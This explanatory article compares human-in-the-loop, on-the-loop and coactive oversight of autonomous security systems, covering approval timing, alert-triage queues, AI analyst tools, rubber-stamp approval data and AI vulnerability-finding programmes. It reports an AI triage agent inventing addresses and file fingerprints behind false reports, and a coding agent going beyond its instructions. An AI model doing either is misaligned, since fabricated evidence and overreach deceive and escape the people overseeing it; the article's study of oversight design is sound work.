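# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and coactive oversight of autonomous security systems

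## Approving, supervising and working jointly: the three designs

An autonomous security system chooses and carries out protective or security-testing actions without a person performing each step. Some monitor a company's computers and disconnect infected ones from the network. Others block hostile traffic, search software for flaws and write fixes, or fire at incoming missiles. People set the limits on what such a system may do. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a primer from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an autonomous system as one to which a human has given "delegated and bounded authority" to decide and act.

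Oversight design is the arrangement of who proposes, approves, performs, watches and reverses an action, which determines how much of a decision people keep for themselves. Under a human-in-the-loop design, the system may not carry out a given action until a person approves it. Under a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop, veto or reverse it. Coactive design is a method, originally from robotics, of building a system around the ways people and machines depend on each other while working on the same task at the same time. In human-out-of-the-loop operation, the system acts with no person able to intervene in time, and people only set it up and audit it. A supervised system also operates this way, even if nobody chose it, when its supervisor is always too slow to intervene.

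### One decision in seven steps

Suppose a company keeps its shared documents on one file server, and at two in the morning the server shows signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Monitoring software on the server first detects that one process is rewriting 4,000 files a minute. It interprets this as probable ransomware, though a backup or compression job can look much the same. It then proposes to isolate the server by cutting every network connection except the one to the security tools. Someone or something approves the proposal, and the system carries it out. Somebody then has to monitor whether the encryption stops and what else the isolation disrupts. If the alarm was false, the last step is to reconnect the server.

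Isolating the server is a form of containment, an action that stops an attack from spreading. Every employee and program that relies on the server loses access to it until someone reconnects it. The three designs divide the seven steps differently.

| Step | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop | Coactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | System | System | System | Both |
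| Interpret | System, then the person checks | System | System | Both, exchanging findings |
| Propose | System | System | System | Either |
| Approve | Person | Nobody, though the person may veto | Nobody; people wrote the rules beforehand | Depends on the action |
| Act | System | System | System | Either |
| Watch | Person and system | Person | Auditors, later, from the logs | Each watches the other |
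| Reverse | Person | Person | Person, after the harm | Either |

### The same server under each design

With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A request to isolate the server goes to an analyst in the security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. Unless she approves it, the server stays connected and the encryption continues, even if she is only away from her desk or busy with earlier requests. To decide sensibly, she needs to know beforehand what the process is, what depends on the server and how often this kind of alarm is wrong. Hobbs and Li recommend the design for discrete actions with long periods between decisions, such as planning a trajectory. It is therefore poorly suited to ransomware that encrypts 4,000 files a minute.

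The on-the-loop version isolates the server at once and tells the analyst afterwards. The system has the authority to act within its limits, and she has the authority to overrule it. Her silence now counts as consent, so the server stays isolated unless she intervenes. Because nobody asks her to decide, she has to notice for herself when something is wrong. She therefore needs to know what the system has just done, what a normal night looks like and how to undo the action. This is arguably the harder job, though it looks easier. According to Hobbs and Li, the design suits situations where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval.

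When no one is watching, an approval design therefore fails by doing too little, and a supervision design fails by doing too much. Which failure is worse depends on the server. A company might accept losing its document archive for an hour because of a false alarm, but a hospital might not accept the same outage on the machine that runs its drug orders.

With no person in the loop, the system isolates the server under a fixed rule, whether or not anyone responds overnight, and logs the action for someone to read at nine in the morning. The people who write the rule must know in advance which servers the system must never isolate and how many rewritten files should trigger isolation. Hobbs and Li see a place for this approach where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

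In the coactive version, the software shows the analyst the suspicious process while it is still tracing where the process came from, instead of waiting until it has a finished proposal. She remembers that the finance team archives its records at the end of each quarter, and types that in. The software compares accounts and finds that the archive job runs under a different account. She blocks the suspicious account while the software searches neighbouring machines for the same process. Each can do its part well only because of what the other does, which designers call interdependence. It requires observability (each can see what the other is doing), predictability (each can anticipate what the other will do) and directability (each can change what the other does).

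In this version, if the human does not respond, the system keeps searching neighbouring machines, which needs no human input, but the question about the archive job stays open. The designers have to write a separate rule for whether the server stays connected in the meantime. Joint work does not settle who may disconnect the server, so a coactive system still needs an approval rule or a veto rule for an action as drastic as isolation.

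### Loose and strict senses of "in the loop"

Many writers use "human-in-the-loop" for any human involvement. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to an open-source toolkit for AI security testing, uses the phrase for a way of working in which people and AI define and carry out security tasks together, which is close to coactive design. But in the same way of working, the AI suggests options and the human makes the final decision, which is approval.

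Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, complain that the term lacks a well-defined formal meaning and try to supply one from the theory of computation. They model the machine as a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. A question is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Three set-ups follow:

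- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine asks no real questions. The person can let it run or halt it.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

A driver can use a route planner in three ways. Someone who can only accept or reject a single route is monitoring trivially. Someone who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, and someone who plans the trip with the machine from the start is in an involved interaction.

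In the file server example, an analyst who can only approve or refuse the isolation falls under trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with a limited kind of human-on-the-loop. Their classification oddly puts approval and veto in the same category because their model assumes that the person answers instantly. It therefore leaves out what happens before she answers, which is most of what matters while ransomware is running. The classification is still useful for measuring how far a person can shape an outcome beyond yes or no. An analyst who can choose between isolating the server, disabling one account and killing one process has more real control than one who can only approve or refuse isolation, even if both count as "in the loop".

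Cowen and Williams (2021) distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" differently in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by a NATO-linked air power centre. They define a person in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation, and a person on the loop as controlling only its planning. Their definition therefore places someone with a stop button in the loop, whereas most others place that person on the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics and AI, adds "over-the-loop", for strategic oversight without fine control, and "beside-the-loop", for work in tandem with the machine.

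From here on, "human-in-the-loop" is used only in the narrow sense, for systems that need a person's approval before they act. The test is whether the system still acts if the person does nothing.

### Where the terms come from

Automation was graded by level before the loop terms came into use. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At level one the person does everything. In the later, more familiar wording of the scale, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level seven it acts and then must inform the person. At level ten it acts and ignores the person. Human-in-the-loop corresponds to level five, and human-on-the-loop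 to levels six and seven, provided that the person at level seven can still undo the action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, monitoring the file server can be fully automatic while isolating it still requires a person's approval. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. The analyst, for example, moves from answering requests to watching for mistakes. Coactive design has no obvious place on a scale of this kind, because on such a scale the computer can do more only if the person does less.

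The term "on the loop" spread through military writing about drones. In *Keeping the Human Involved*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Brandon Baker of the US Air Force argued for taking the man "out of the loop" and putting him "on the loop", so that one pilot would command a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft instead of flying one. Humans would still decide on airstrikes, so the same aircraft would fly under human supervision but fire only on a human decision. Most security systems similarly combine oversight designs, because each design applies to a particular action rather than to the whole product.

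When the phrase entered computer security, it came with an argument about speed. *Man-on-the-Loop Architecture Research and Prototyping* (2018) is a fact sheet from the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It repeats a 2016 warning by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that the scale and speed of cyber-attacks will overwhelm human-in-the-loop defences. The fact sheet gives no measurements to support this, and the prototype it describes analysed intelligence data rather than defending a network. The stated goal is for staff to have enough confidence in the system that they "do not feel impelled to jump back into the loop".

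European policy adopted these terms in April 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) listed human-in-command as a third approach to oversight, alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued the same day, defined all three in a footnote. The footnote describes human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop is the ability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor its operation. This is weaker than the definition above, because people who can monitor a system cannot necessarily stop a particular action.

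Human-in-command is the power to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. This power usually belongs to someone other than the analyst. In the example, the head of security holds it, and allowed automatic isolation of file servers at night but forbade it for the payroll database. Human-in-command can sit above any of the other designs, but it does not itself give anyone a way to save the server at two in the morning.

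In a guide to the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, repeats the three approaches under the names participation, control and command. The article lists powers that overseers of high-risk AI systems should have, including the power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button, but it doesn't prescribe any of the three approaches.

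### The timing condition

A stop button is worth something only to a person who can reach it in time. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, makes the same point about automated decisions in general: human judgement helps in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports it. For supervision, the requirement fits in one line:

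*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window*

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. The EDPS describes a narrower "critical window", which closes when an output takes effect. For an irreversible action, such as launching a missile, the two windows are nearly the same. If a system isolates a server from the network, the server can be reconnected, so the intervention window stays open after the isolation.

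The timing can be tight, as in this example with invented numbers. A scheduled compression job triggers a false alarm, and at 2:00 the system isolates the server and alerts the analyst. A warehouse program that reads its packing lists from the server has ten minutes of work in memory. If the server is still isolated at 2:10, the packing line stops and the morning lorries leave half empty. The analyst needs three minutes to notice the alert among the others, four to trace the process to the compression job, one to decide and one to reconnect the server. That takes nine minutes, so the lorries leave full. On a busier night she takes five minutes to notice the alert, which brings the total to eleven. The supervision then fails, although her authority, training and stop button have not changed. A designer therefore has to check the condition against nights when the analyst responds slowly, not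 against the average.

A veto period may not help. Suppose the system announces the isolation and waits sixty seconds before acting. The analyst needs eight minutes before she can decide, so she can't make use of the wait, and if the attack is real, another 4,000 files are lost during it.

Approval avoids the wrongful isolation but gives an attacker more time. If she takes nine minutes to approve and carry out the isolation of a server that really is under attack, the ransomware encrypts 36,000 files after the alarm. A system that isolates the server within fifteen seconds limits that to 1,000.

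Designers can change either side of the inequality. An alert that names the process and its owner shortens the time to understand. A milder first action, such as blocking one account's access to the files, lengthens the window because it stops less of the business. A late alert shortens the window, so an analyst warned at 2:02 has eight minutes left. Chiodo and colleagues list delayed notification and insufficient reaction time as failures of process and workflow, separate from human failings such as fatigue. The analyst named in the log for missing the window by a minute on the busy night has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

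Meeting the condition does not make supervision effective. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and others: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement and the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. Time most directly affects the power to intervene, and more of it does not help an analyst who cannot tell a compression job from ransomware.

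When no person can meet the condition, a designer can make the machine wait for the human instead. Hobbs and Li describe a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have, so a pilot who is awake and able always gets the first chance. They report that it has saved 13 pilots. Its designers ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's main task last.

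## Human approval in alert triage at security operations centres

Alert triage means deciding which security alerts are real and urgent. Detection tools on a company's computers and network raise an alert whenever activity matches a rule, and a ticketing system queues the alerts for analysts. Most alerts come from harmless events that happen to match a rule, but someone has to check them to find out which.

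Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, put the number of alerts at a few dozen a day in small security operations centres and tens of thousands in large organisations. Fuchs (2026), in a paper published by the certification body GIAC, puts the figure for enterprises at more than 3,000 a day and cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

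### Who looks at an alert, and who approves what

Security operations centres usually divide their analysts into tiers. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) describe the tiers at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks round the clock, in *LLMs in the SOC*. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage and pass on the cases they cannot resolve. Tier 2 analysts coordinate the response to moderate incidents, examine the logs further and review the junior analysts' work. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents, including containment.

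Handling a tier 1 ticket is mostly clerical work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university handle an alert about traffic to a suspicious outside address. The analyst checks the address against threat intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device held that internal address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts, and they found that much of a shift was spent copying values from one browser tab to the next. Deciding whether an alert was an intrusion or another false alarm took a small fraction of the time.

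Software can look up information about an alert without human approval, because lookups change nothing. Closing the ticket as harmless, escalating it, or containing the threat should require approval. If nobody answers a request to close a ticket, it stays open and takes up analysts' attention, whereas an unanswered containment request leaves the intruder active.

### How long an alert waits

Approval needs enough people to do the approving. Load is the share of the analysts' time that incoming alerts use up:

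*load = arrivals per hour × hours per review ÷ number of analysts*

Fuchs's figure of 3,000 alerts a day is equivalent to 125 an hour. The median ticket in the university study took 11.5 minutes, with AI help. At that pace, 24 analysts on duty around the clock would have a load of one. Staffing those shifts takes about 100 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. This rough estimate could be too high, because many tools merge related alerts into one ticket and the study included interruptions in its ticket times. It could also be too low, because the median doesn't reflect the few tickets that take hours.

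At a load above one, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts. A reviewer who can handle 15 alerts an hour and receives 16 falls behind by about eight alerts in an eight-hour shift. A load of exactly one also produces a backlog that grows without limit if alerts arrive at random, because the reviewer cannot save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. In practice, centres avoid an endless queue by leaving some alerts uninvestigated, such as the half reported by Fuchs.

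Waits become long well before the load reaches one. For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times, queueing theory gives the mean time from an alert's arrival to the decision:

*mean time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)*

Here μ is the number of reviews the person can complete in an hour and λ is the number of alerts that arrive in an hour. If μ is 15, a review takes four minutes on average. When 12 alerts arrive an hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 20 minutes, including 16 minutes of waiting. At 14 alerts an hour, the average time triples to an hour, even though the reviewer can still complete reviews faster than alerts arrive.

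The acceptable delay depends on how fast the intruder moves. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It describes this average "breakout time" as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike is a security company that sells faster response, so it has an interest in reporting short times, but even 48 minutes would be tight for a busy reviewer.

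Under the same assumptions, the share of alerts that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(μ − λ)t), if the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. For a reviewer who can handle 15 an hour:

| Alerts per hour | Load | Mean time to decision | Share taking over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 9% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 23% |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour | 62% |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours | 79% |

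Decisions come too late more often than the table shows, because an intruder's 29 minutes start at the break-in rather than at the alert. If detection takes ten of those minutes, the share of late decisions at 12 alerts an hour rises from 23% to 39%. Carrying out the decision then takes more time. Approval usually comes too late to stop the 27-second intruder even when the queue is empty, because the average review takes four minutes. Some systems therefore contain the threat first and let a person reverse the action afterwards.

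For slower attacks, centres can shorten reviews, which helps more than one might expect. If AI assistance cuts the average review from four minutes to three, a reviewer can handle 20 alerts an hour, and with 14 arriving each hour, the mean time to a decision drops from an hour to ten minutes. Centres can also filter alerts, rank them by urgency and group related ones. Ranking shortens the wait for the highest-ranked alerts, but those at the bottom may never reach a reviewer, in which case the software has in effect dismissed them without approval. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, concludes that filtering, ranking and grouping cannot fully remove the limit set by analysts' attention.

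### A²C: software that decides when to ask

A²C is a framework for sending people only the alerts that software cannot settle. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, developed and tested it at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The same group also proposed it in a journal article on alert fatigue, which CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* page describes as a vision paper. An alert passes through up to four steps:

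1. A detector flags suspicious activity and sends the log to a component called the rejector, which scores how closely the log resembles the kinds of attack the system already knows.
2. If the score is above a threshold, a classifier names the attack and the system responds without any human involvement.
3. If not, an analyst receives the log, together with the reason for the referral, the classifier's best guesses and any relevant threat reports. She makes the decision.
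4. If she can't reach one, she starts a joint investigation with an AI "collaborator". She can tell it to run further analyses and it can suggest next steps, until she is satisfied with the evidence and decides.

The third step keeps a human in the loop. The fourth comes close to coactive design, but the joint work begins only once the analyst is stuck.

Human review depends on the rejector, which decides whether an alert goes to an analyst or to the classifier. Its designers could train it only on known attacks, so it learns to recognise activity that resembles them and refers anything else to an analyst. If a new attack looks enough like a known one, the rejector sends the alert to the classifier and no analyst sees it.

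The threshold also sets the analysts' workload. Suppose a centre receives 100 alerts an hour and its one reviewer can handle 15. The mean time to decision is 20 minutes if 12% of alerts are referred to her, but rises to an hour if a slightly more cautious threshold refers 14%. A more cautious threshold can therefore slow the centre's response to the attacks the software does not recognise. The score also measures only familiarity, so a well-known attack on a hospital's drug-order server counts as an easy case, however much damage the automatic response might do. A centre that adopted A²C would need a separate rule for high-stakes machines.

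Tariq and colleagues tested the framework on three image datasets and on KDDCup99, a network traffic dataset from 1999. They divided the attacks in the traffic data into those the AI was trained to recognise, those the expert might recognise, and those unfamiliar to both. They measured performance by F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications. The classifier alone scored 99.5% on the first group and 33.4% on the whole dataset. Referral to an expert raised the overall score to only 35.2%, mainly because the expert's group contained few samples. Joint investigation raised it to 96.2%.

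No human took part in the experiment. The researchers simulated the expert by fixing which attacks she could recognise, and simulated the joint investigation by fixing its success rate at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The 96.2% score assumes a success rate of 100%. At 50%, the score was 65.7%, which is exactly half the gain, and the score rose linearly with the success rate across all four settings. The result therefore follows from the assumed success rate, and the experiment did not test whether an analyst and an AI would achieve that rate. It did measure the rejector, which sorted known from unknown traffic correctly 96.4% of the time.

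In a second experiment, the language model GPT-4 played both the AI collaborator and three analysts with different levels of experience. Each pair examined one sample of each of seven unfamiliar attacks. The best pairs scored 85.7%, from five correct answers and two recommendations of caution, which earned half a point each. All seven samples were attacks, so a program that always answered "intrusion" would have scored 100%. A²C is a sensible way to route alerts, but its most distinctive step will remain untested until someone replaces the simulated analysts with real ones, as the team planned to do.

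### What analysts do with AI help

Security analysts have so far used language models mostly for small tasks. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, the largest share, analysts asked what a command did or how to write one. Another 22% were requests for help with wording, and 11% concerned code. Three-quarters of the multi-step conversations contained only two or three queries. The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves.

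That outcome was likely because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could hardly have judged an alert in context. Use was voluntary and uneven, and one enthusiast made about 600 of the queries. The study shows what analysts ask a model that can only answer questions, but not what they would do with one that investigates alerts and proposes a verdict.

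In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study with 25 practitioners from across the security profession, most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence. A majority rejected them for core security decisions, including detection and incident analysis, and over-reliance was a central concern.

Albanese and colleagues tested an AI agent that read a ticket, looked up addresses and files in a threat intelligence service, searched the logs and suggested a verdict. They ran it on ten real tickets from a university security operations centre, then investigated the same tickets by hand. The agent found relevant intelligence for eight. On the other two it invented addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, sent them to the lookup tools and wrote incorrect reports based on the results. An approver who read only the finished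 report would have seen real lookups of items that were never in the alert. Ten tickets are too few to establish an error rate, and the team did not time the analysts, but these failures show why an approver needs to see where each item came from.

Several of the same researchers then built the Companion, the tool for daily use that Banstola and colleagues studied. It investigated each ticket and drafted the closing report, and the analyst decided what to file under her own name. It could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

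Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It reported its lookups in text, which analysts did not accept even when it was right, because a language model can make up a lookup result. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could write text but not produce images, so the screenshot was evidence that an analyst could check at a glance. The other 105 tickets came after that change, which fits a recommendation by Singh and colleagues that such tools should put evidence before recommendations.

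The analysts were far more willing to use the Companion's research than its conclusions. They reused its text on 91% of tickets, kept its verdict on 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. The last figure overstates their agreement because it includes 38 tickets on which the Companion found nothing wrong and so recommended no action. Analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 of the other 70 tickets, or nearly half, though in two of those cases someone had already taken the action.

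Analysts often had good reason to disagree with the Companion. Fifteen of the alerts that it labelled uncertain and analysts closed as harmless came from one rule, which looked for a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a tool would be odd on a company network, but the analysts knew that university students do it all the time, which was information the Companion lacked. An analyst also caught an invented domain name by asking where it had come from.

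Analysts in the study also accepted all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts and never added an action it had not recommended. Their changes almost always reduced the response to a ticket. All 38 alerts may have been harmless, as most alerts are, but no independent analyst rechecked the tickets for wrongly dismissed attacks. The study therefore shows that analysts corrected the Companion's false alarms, but leaves open whether they would have caught an attack it missed.

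The Companion probably saved time too. The two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimates of 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, no faster than the estimate for complex tickets, but also reported saving time. This evidence comes from the tool's builders and covers only one centre and tickets that the analysts chose themselves. One analyst said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Such reliance could shorten the queue, but it might also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

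### Does approval become rubber-stamping?

The largest body of data on this question comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic interprets the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve requests without looking at them.

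A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when nearly all requests are safe. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a careful reviewer who stops nine of the ten approves 991 (99.1%). A careless reviewer who stops only one approves 999 (99.9%), and so lets through nine times as many dangerous requests with nearly the same approval rate.

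Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently do not approve everything. But people turn down a plan because they would like the work done differently, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence that users approve commands inattentively than it seems.

A better test of human approval is to plant a request that should be refused. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once per session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

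This is strong evidence that approval can quickly become a formality, though the exact figures may not carry over. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been careless. Those who click fastest also see the most requests, so part of the decline may reflect who reached the fiftieth request rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier as the default. Still, a refusal rate of 17% near the start of a session is poor, even without the later decline.

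About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command. An approval design that interrupts people too often may therefore leave no human in the loop, even if the organisation relying on it never chose that.

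In an earlier test, Anthropic's replacement, a classifier, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic conceded that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Security analysts in the university study behaved differently from the paid testers, and several features of their work may explain this. They signed their reports, had the evidence in front of them, and knew things about the network that were not available to the software. Together they also handled 108 tickets with the Companion in three months, whereas a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with planted attacks in a busy centre, so it is unknown how long the analysts would stay sceptical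 if they had to handle 14 alerts an hour.

An overloaded analyst can let alerts wait, leave some unopened, or spend less time on each. If 14 alerts arrive an hour and she cuts her average review from four minutes to 20 seconds, the mean time to decision falls from an hour to about 22 seconds. A manager who looks only at response times would see a great improvement, even if the analyst were missing attacks. A centre can check for this by adding a few known attacks to the queue each week and counting how many its analysts approve for closure.

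## Human review of software flaws and patches found by AI

Security teams respond to attacks, and they also try to remove the software flaws that make attacks possible. Someone has to find a flaw, prove it is real, and write a patch, a change to the code that removes it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has twice run contests in which machines had to do all of this without people.

### Two contests without people

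DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines received programs written for the contest, searched them for flaws, attacked their rivals' copies and patched their own. DARPA's *CGC* describes the network as air-gapped, or cut off from outside connections, so the teams could not help their machines. The machines played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. The makers of a machine called Mayhem won the first prize of $2 million (DARPA, 2016).

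People had still decided beforehand what counted as a good patch. Brumley (2018), whose team won the contest with a system called Mayhem, describes the scoring in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. DARPA's referee system checked whether a patch was itself open to attack, whether the program kept all its functions, and how much the patch slowed it down. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem could score better by leaving the flawed program running, unless the program seemed to be under attack. DARPA announced a ranking rather than a count of flaws because points decided the contest.

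The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, reports that seven systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

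The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues instead count 25 unplanted flaws found and 12 patched.

DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task, but not every task was a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could also be a proof that a flaw exists, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. This figure is too high for a single system because it includes failed attempts and the work of several teams on the same flaw.

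Mistakes also had smaller consequences in the contest than they would elsewhere. A system lost only 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and no bank or hospital was running the patched code.

### One flaw from discovery to release

People approve nearly every step when AI works on real software. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's AI models to find flaws in important software so that its owners can fix them. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an attack that forges certificates, the credentials that show a website is genuine. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. wolfSSL had a patch by 22 May.

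The model did the finding and the proving. In the programme's usual procedure, a flaw of this kind then has to get past people at six points:

| Point | What a person has to do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A researcher, usually at an outside security firm, reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity | The flaw stays on Anthropic's list |
| Disclosure | The firm or Anthropic checks for an existing fix and sends a report | The maintainers, who look after the code, don't hear of it |
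| Acceptance | A maintainer agrees that the flaw is real and worth fixing | Nobody starts on a patch |
| Patch | A maintainer writes a fix, or adapts one that the AI suggested, and adds it to the code | The flaw stays in the code |
| Release | The maintainers publish a new version | Users keep the flawed version |
| Installation | Device makers and administrators install it | Their devices stay open to attack |

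At each of these points, the flaw stays in place if nobody acts, as expected in a human-in-the-loop design. Disclosure, however, does not depend on anyone's approval. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally publishes a flaw after a set period even if there is no patch, so a maintainer who never responds keeps the patch out of the code but does not prevent disclosure. The period is 90 days for flaws reported before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, it drops to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a 14-day extension available to maintainers who are making progress.

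Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched by then. The average presumably covers the flaws that were quick to patch and will rise as slower patches are finished.

### What a "reported" flaw is

The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

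| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, produced a less favorable count from the ledger that accompanies the dashboard. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Another 193 were awaiting a report, and the remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

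Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them and found that the 217 are those of the 629 patched flaws that the ledger lists as "fixed". The choice of denominator matters more than the choice of count. The 217 are 0.6% of all candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen, whereas the 629 are 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. The second percentage is the fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, and it is still low.

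Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as "reported" once someone has sent the maintainer a report, whether or not a person confirmed the flaw first. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) went out without the independent check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Poireault's article is therefore wrong to call all the remaining ledger entries validated. Maintainers may not have read every report either, since 29% have had no reply.

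A reported flaw may already be fixed. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. A real flaw may also never be useful to criminals. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. The low number is only partly reassuring, because timely patches may have prevented attackers from exploiting others.

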